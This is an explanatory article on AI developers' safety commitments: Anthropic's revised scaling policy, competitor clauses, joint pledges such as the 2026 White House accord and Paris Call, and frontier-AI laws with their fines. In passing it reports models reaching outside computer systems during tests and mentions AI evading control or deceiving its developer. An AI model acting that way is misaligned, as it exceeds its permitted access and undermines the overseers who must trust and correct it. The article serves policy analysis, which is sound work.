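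Anthropic kept a few commitments from the rest of the old policy that hold whatever its rivals do, and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry. It also introduced the Risk Reports and the roadmap of non-binding goals. If it believes the industry is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose much of that risk anyway, it has to publish its comparison with those rivals and say what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. A finding that would once have pointed towards a pause can now lead to a published explanation. Anthropic also says it "will strive" not to lower a roadmap goal simply because it can't reach it.

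GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. Omissions like these are the hardest changes to spot because nothing in the new document marks them.

Anthropic's old policy had an automated-research threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked remotely. If a model crossed it, the company had to prepare an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, kept only the much higher one about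 doubling the pace of progress, and reduced the affirmative case to a recommendation.

Anthropic has made four smaller updates since then:

- Version 3.1, in April, defined "double the rate of progress" more clearly and spelled out that the company remained free to pause when no rule required it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
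- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to substitute for scarce expert skill, where before it had only to help significantly. But the weapon need only threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19, where before the harm had to be far greater.
- Version 3.4, in July, reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose its redactions to the public.

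Version 3.3 shows why it is often hard to tell whether a revision is stricter. It made one half of the threshold harder for a model to reach and the other half easier, so the effect depends on which half was keeping a model from meeting the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main defence is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also had a practical problem. For the highest levels of danger, its old policy pointed towards protection against the best-resourced states. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that nobody could yet achieve the very top level of security and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the safeguards for those levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it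 said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made the case for it in more detail. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is not neutral. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

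Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave people the wrong incentives. When declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could stop the company for years, the staff who assess it are under pressure to conclude that it hasn't. The announcement about Opus 4.6 closely fits this worry, although it doesn't show that anyone distorted the assessment. In May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached the biological weapons threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But those safeguards were practical to apply, and the pressure would be much greater if crossing the threshold meant a long pause.

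Removing the penalty is one way to relieve that pressure. Another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic replies that no established organisation does this kind of work. GovAI's paper responds that committing to work with such organisations would help create them.

Critics complain that Anthropic let people rely on a promise that it turned out not to mean. They don't necessarily dispute the incentives. One recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding the company to the mast, and others say that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the hope was for such policies to shape regulation. The original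 proposal for these policies, which Karnofsky helped the testing organisation METR to develop, included escape clauses.

Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, but Anthropic published two more versions of its policy after that, in March and May, and kept the "public commitment" in the opening line. An employee who wants to change a policy doesn't speak for the company, and Anthropic may not have decided anything yet. But somebody closely involved with the policy already thought a central part of it was a mistake, and outsiders had no way to know.

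The competitor clause covered only the situation in which a rival was crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 also removes the duty to pause when rivals are reasonably careful but Anthropic can't get strong evidence that they are.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken the promise in the narrow sense. It says that it had not yet faced the choice between pausing alone and going ahead, and it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. But it withdrew the promise before it came due, a bit like an insurer that cancels flood cover, as the contract allows, while the river is rising. The insurer hasn't refused a claim, but its customers bought the cover for exactly this situation. People who joined or defended Anthropic because of the pause commitment have a fair complaint, even though the policy's terms always allowed changes.

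### GovAI's change of mind

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. They doubted that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead would have the same effect. They also worried about lost trust, and about the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

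They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and honoured it, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to go ahead, which no other developer did in a structured way.

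Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The pause commitment was meant to ensure that future safeguards arrived before the models that needed them, and Anthropic no longer promises those safeguards.

GovAI researchers argued that if stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic partly answered this criticism in June 2026, when it called for the government to have authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). But according to Nathan Calvin, the bill it drafted later that year would have made such blocking very hard.

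### Competitor clauses and dropped risks elsewhere

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, includes a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

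This is tighter than Anthropic's clause of October 2024, which Anthropic could have invoked on a forecast. But because OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the rival, its minimum standard depends on the rival's. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could fall to 41% and still meet that requirement. Only the judgement about overall risk would then stand in the way, and the worse the rival's safeguards are, the easier it is to judge that weakening OpenAI's would add little risk, because someone who can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one.

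The same revision loosened the rule for release. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower on every tracked risk once safeguards were in place. Version 2 instead requires a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Persuasion had been one of the four tracked risks, so OpenAI could not have released a model that was too persuasive. Since April 2025, no level of persuasiveness has triggered any requirement in the framework. OpenAI explained that it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning, whereas Anthropic gave no reason in the case of nuclear and radiological risks.

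In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition went further than either company's. It applied to the whole framework, and DeepMind did not specify how many developers had to fall short, or by how much. Meta's duties also depend on its rivals, because its highest threshold includes the word "uniquely". DeepMind's later revision added harmful manipulation to its framework, which shows that rewriting can also extend a promise.

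Each of these provisions looks reasonable for a single company. Together, they could let several companies loosen their promises because of one careless developer, and each of those companies could then cite the others as further justification.

### Whether a promise that a company can rewrite is a constraint

Critics of Anthropic's 2023 policy objected that the company could change it at any time. They argued that if Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a bad idea, they would amend the policy, so a pause always depended on the leaders wanting one. On this view, the policy described the company's current intentions, and calling it a commitment was misleading.

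The reply is that rewriting has a price. A company that weakens a public promise may lose employees and customers, and may persuade legislators that voluntary promises are worthless. Let *K* be what it would cost the company to keep a promise, and *R* what it would cost to rewrite it. A company that cares only about these costs will keep the promise as long as

K < R

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewriting a safety promise would cost a company $2 billion. The company would keep a promise to run filters that cost $500 million, but it would rewrite a promise to pause for a year if the pause cost $20 billion. So a promise does constrain the company, but only while keeping it costs less than rewriting it.

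Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept its promise to build strong filters against help with biological weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very like the policy. But Anthropic gave up the promise that might have delayed it by years. Promises of this kind are likely to be weakest for the most dangerous models, because those models will probably need the most demanding safeguards.

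A company can also have less to lose from rewriting its promises than it seems. Karnofsky says that version 3.0 took Anthropic a long and effortful year, and the Center for AI Safety later used the dropped commitment against the company. But Anthropic raised more than $81 billion nine months after the change, so investors evidently did not punish it very hard. The next company to weaken its promises may have even less to lose, because it can say that Anthropic did it first. A company also has less to lose if nobody notices the change, so outsiders have a practical reason to compare versions.

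A company can hold back without having promised to. In October, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model back for four months. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported a pause in Anthropic's general releases, which came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. These decisions count in Anthropic's favour and support its claim that flexibility can make a company more cautious. But Anthropic decides when such delays begin and end.

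Developers could make their promises harder to rewrite without giving up the right to amend them. If a weaker version couldn't take effect until six months after publication, a company couldn't rewrite the rules in time to release a model it had just finished. Anthropic could require the trust's consent to any amendment that removes a safeguard. GovAI researchers suggest less demanding measures, such as guaranteeing a minimum of staff or money for the roadmap's goals and requiring board approval before the release of any model above a set level of ability.

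## How to weigh pledges that companies sign together

Joint pledges are harder to rewrite than a company's own framework, but they often start out weak because every signatory has to accept the wording. Frontier developers have agreed to at least seven such pledges since July 2023, four of them between August and December 2026.

Readers can weigh a joint pledge by asking whether it names a specific action, whether it sets a date, who checks compliance, what happens if a company breaks it, and which developers have not signed.

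The oldest of the seven pledges dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them. The companies would test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. They would share information about managing risks, protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, and help outsiders find and report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, research the risks to society, and build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change.

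An outsider could check whether a company kept the first promise, which was to have independent experts test a system before its release. The last promise is so vague that a company could claim to have kept it by selling one chatbot to one hospital. The companies took on the promises "immediately", which makes sense for testing before release, but a company that promised to develop a watermark can always say that it is still developing one. The document sets no penalty and doesn't say who should check whether the companies keep their promises.

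A pledge that a few developers don't sign can still make accidents much less likely, but it may do very little to prevent misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing serious harm, and that good controls cut this to 0.2%. If no company adopts the controls, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 18%. If six sign a pledge and adopt them, it falls to about 9%, even though the other four do nothing. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without filters, and can go to one of the four companies that didn't sign.

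### The pledges of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

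This pledge does very well on the first two tests. On the day of the Paris summit, anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published a framework, and some companies had not. But each company set its own thresholds, so a vague document could still meet the pledge's terms.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate safety commitments under a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research the safety of advanced AI. These promises resemble the American ones of 2023 more than the Seoul ones, because they include no threshold at which a company would hold a model back. The signatories include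 several important developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments.

| Pledge | Specific act | Date | Who checks | After a breach | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Some, such as outside testing before release | "Immediately", but no deadlines | Nobody named | No penalty | Every developer outside the US |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a framework with thresholds | February 2025 | Nobody named, though the public can see the frameworks | No penalty | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
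| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Some, such as safety teams and testing | None | No independent body | No penalty | Every American developer |
| White House testing arrangement, August 2026 | Give the government a model for up to 30 days | Before each release | Federal officials | Unpublished | Open-weight developers, apparently |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | Five dates, added in December | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | No known penalty | Microsoft, Amazon, every Chinese developer |
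| Paris Call, November 2026 | Some, such as shutdown mechanisms | None | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | No penalty | Google, Meta, xAI, every Chinese developer |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Ten broad principles | None reported | Nobody reported | Unclear | No Chinese developer among the reported signatories |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that took part in all six pledges open to American developers. No pledge in the table has a stated penalty.

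### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised:

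1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
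4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking is unusual because it commits signatories to a result. If a signatory's model breaks into another company's computers, the signatory has clearly failed to keep its promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had all reached outside systems during tests.

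The rest of the accord is about procedure. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company builds a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor who finds that it does stop 90% can report that it works as intended. The accord leaves the company to decide whether 90% is enough.

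*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. For example, OpenAI's board had a safety committee, and Anthropic had an outside firm check its procedures about once a year. Signatories that had neither would need to do more to meet the accord.

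### "Morally binding"

According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it voluntary. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company would be wrong to break a morally binding promise, but nobody can make it comply or punish it for refusing.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Involving these agencies might deter a criminal from misusing a model, but it does little about a developer that skips its audit.

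The government has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the work. Trump first spoke of a board of about ten people, but in early October he named four officials to lead the force instead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. The force adopted its charter in the middle of the month and told developers to report incidents, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026) quotes its warning in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Without legal powers, though, the force has to rely on publicity and on whatever else companies want from the administration.

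The administration also has reasons to be lenient with the signatories. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Neither fact shows that the force will ignore a breach, but a checker with no such ties would be more convincing.

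### The December deadlines

For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on five, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (The list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of it.)

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | How easily outsiders can tell |
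|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Fairly easily, though a company could rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Easily, because the announcement is the act |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
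| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Hardly at all, because a company can aim to meet and not do so |

The dates make the accord much easier to judge, and the first three arrive within weeks, but they mostly cover preparations. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list also sets no date for publishing or fixing what they find. The controls have no common deadline, so each company will choose its own when it writes its roadmap. The signatories also promise to meet regularly and update their standards, but the accord sets no schedule for this.

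The order is also a little odd, because an auditor who starts on 31 December could wait a month for the standards to audit against. Hiring an auditor first may still make sense if the auditor helps expose weak standards before they are settled, but a company could equally write standards that it knows it will pass.

Reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, whereas Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the whole accord nonbinding. "Voluntary" seems more accurate, since LaCasse also says that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline.

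Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord does cover the three companies in the lead.

### Testing before release

The August 2026 arrangement grew out of the executive order that Trump signed in June. At a White House meeting on 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a scheme that lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together how the scheme works from reports and people familiar with it.

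The scheme reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't share) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. Companies submit a nearly launch-ready version for review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the company's staff have limited access. If the limits on staff are real, they matter a lot, because promises about release seldom restrict internal use, and this one would restrict it for up to a month.

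Unlike any other joint pledge, the arrangement therefore names a specific act and has a checker from outside the industry. Its weakness is secrecy, because if a company released a powerful model without submitting it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had broken its word or the model had fallen outside the scheme. Critics on both sides of the regulation debate object to rules made in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

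Smaller developers have a commercial complaint as well. Only a handful of companies were involved, and the scheme appears to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their makers avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also makes the scheme less effective for safety, because it omits the open-weight releases that worry US officials most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

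### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The version that the Dutch government published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that urgently need results. Joint texts can evidently change too, at least while they are still open for signature.

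The firmest promise in the Paris Call is that developers will install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. The promise on outside testing is much weaker, because developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing could cite its existing practice as a reason not to allow more.

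In another passage, the signatories use much tougher language, committing to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, with independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. This commitment depends on those authorities having set or recognised such standards. On early warnings, the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, not to set one up.

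The French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, because the text has no deadlines and no common limit on how much risk a company may take, so two signatories could set very different limits and both comply. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

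The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer still. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted them over two months. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether they bind anyone. An employee may still find it useful to quote a chief executive's words back in an argument, but an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken one of the principles.

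### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It appears to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

Such a body could set the common standard that the White House accord lacks. Each of the six signatories is due to have its own minimum internal standards by 31 January, so there could be six different minimums. With a common standard, an auditor could judge every company against the same requirements, and each company would no longer decide for itself what "operating as intended" means.

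The independence of a standards body founded by the three largest developers would depend on who pays for it, who appoints its leaders, and whether it can publish a finding against a founder. The same question applies to the Frontier Model Forum, which depends on its members' fees. Smaller developers would also have reason to worry if these competitors wrote the standard that customers and legislators came to expect.

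### Whether joint pledges are worth having

Companies can make joint pledges quickly. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, and then drafted it. Congress had spent months on AI bills without bringing one to the House floor. But the companies agreed quickly partly because the text settled little, and the first dates came two months later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

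A joint pledge can set a minimum standard for all its signatories, which should let competing developers promise more than they would separately. This works only if each believes that the others will comply. If audit findings stay secret, a company that keeps the pledge can't tell whether its competitors are keeping it too or getting ahead by ignoring it.

Finally, a pledge can be a step towards law. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it was already working on the executive order whose compute threshold three state laws later adopted. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large frontier developers to do so. Neither pledge necessarily caused the law that followed, but a company that has publicly agreed to do something will find it awkward to tell legislators that it can't be done.

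The 2026 accord could lead to legislation or help companies resist it. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets David Sacks as treating it as mission accomplished. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, so the companies had reason to want something to show the public. If the auditors' findings become public in 2027, legislators will have evidence about which controls work and which they should require. Otherwise, the accord will be more useful to companies that want to argue against a law.

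## How to tell which commitments the law enforces

No joint pledge has a stated penalty, but since 1 January 2026 California has been able to fine large frontier developers that break their own safety frameworks. Whether a promise is legally enforceable depends on which document it appears in and whether a law covers the model and its developer.

### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

SB 53's central provision requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use. But the law sets no safety standard of its own. The developer only has to describe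 how it "approaches" each subject, so it can choose its own thresholds.

Two other provisions make the framework enforceable. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. In AGORA's copy of the law, the penalty section also applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

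Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will spend two weeks testing whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. If the company releases a model after three days of testing, the Attorney General can sue. If the framework had promised outside testing "where appropriate", the Attorney General would have very little to enforce. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

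A company can also weaken its framework. It must then publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", but no official has to approve the change or accept the justification. The company in the example could probably cut the two weeks to three days on 1 March, release the model on 5 March and publish the revised framework on 31 March without breaking the law. But it would have to summarise its risk assessments by the release date, and the summary might reveal the shorter test. Anthropic's own rule is stricter than the statute because it requires a new version to be public by the day it takes effect.

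SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law counts a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on hospital computers that killed 200 people would count if the model ran it alone, but probably not if human hackers directed it. The definition doesn't cover large-scale manipulation of voters.

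### The four laws compared

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but developers have until 2028 to meet its framework and audit requirements.

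The European Union's AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would therefore comply with the laws of the three American states but could still break European law. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the Act's duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta declined, but the duties apply either way. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission must take a company's commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

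| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries | Framework to the Commission, with a public summary where needed |
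| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | No annual audit, but the Commission can test models itself |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff, who can sue | Nothing in the act | Protects safety staff | EU whistleblower directive applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
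| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency | European Commission |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* confirms when the European duties took effect. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that only the Commission enforces them, through its AI Office, so a developer doesn't face 27 national regulators.

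All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But their definition of a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if somebody is killed or hurt as a result. A model that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody might therefore fall outside the definition, unless it had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European Code covers the theft of weights whether or not anyone is hurt, and gives developers five days to report it.

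The public won't see the state reports either, because all three laws exempt them from public records requests, though California must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027. Large developers also send each state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn something about models that companies never release, but outsiders can't use these summaries to check whether a developer has kept a promise.

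Illinois is the only state that requires audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and because there are so few large frontier developers, an auditor may be reluctant to upset one. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee auditors, which would at least let it act against a lax one, and that Virginia is studying a similar arrangement.

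California's protection for whistleblowers is the strongest of the three. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their company poses a substantial danger or has broken the law. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Illinois protects similar employees but, as Wilson Sonsini points out, allows no private suits under its act. Both laws protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. An employee who went to a journalist or an outside testing organisation would have to rely on other laws for protection.

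### Whether the fines are large enough

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the bottom of the "large" category, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue. The European Act's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be $15 million, so the €15 million figure would apply as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar. At an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro, the maximum would be $17.25 million, or about 3.5% of revenue.

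Let *F* be the fine, *p* the chance of having to pay it and *G* what the company gains by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will obey if

pF > G

Suppose that skipping a promised test lets the company release a model two weeks early, and that the model adds 10% to its revenue. The company would gain about $1.9 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. A $3 million fine, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was at least 64%. The European maximum would deter it if it thought the chance was at least about 11%.

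The difference grows with the company. At $50 billion in revenue, the same two weeks would be worth $192 million and California's fine would be 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's legislators originally wanted fines of up to $10 million and then $30 million. Even those would hardly matter to a company that size. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the final stakes "modest".

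This comparison somewhat understates the American fines, because they apply to each violation. If a company released 20 models without the required reports, California could perhaps seek $20 million, although SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The European figure is a maximum, and any fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

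The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to *large* developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue has legal duties that the Attorney General can't enforce with those fines.

### Why companies publish a second framework

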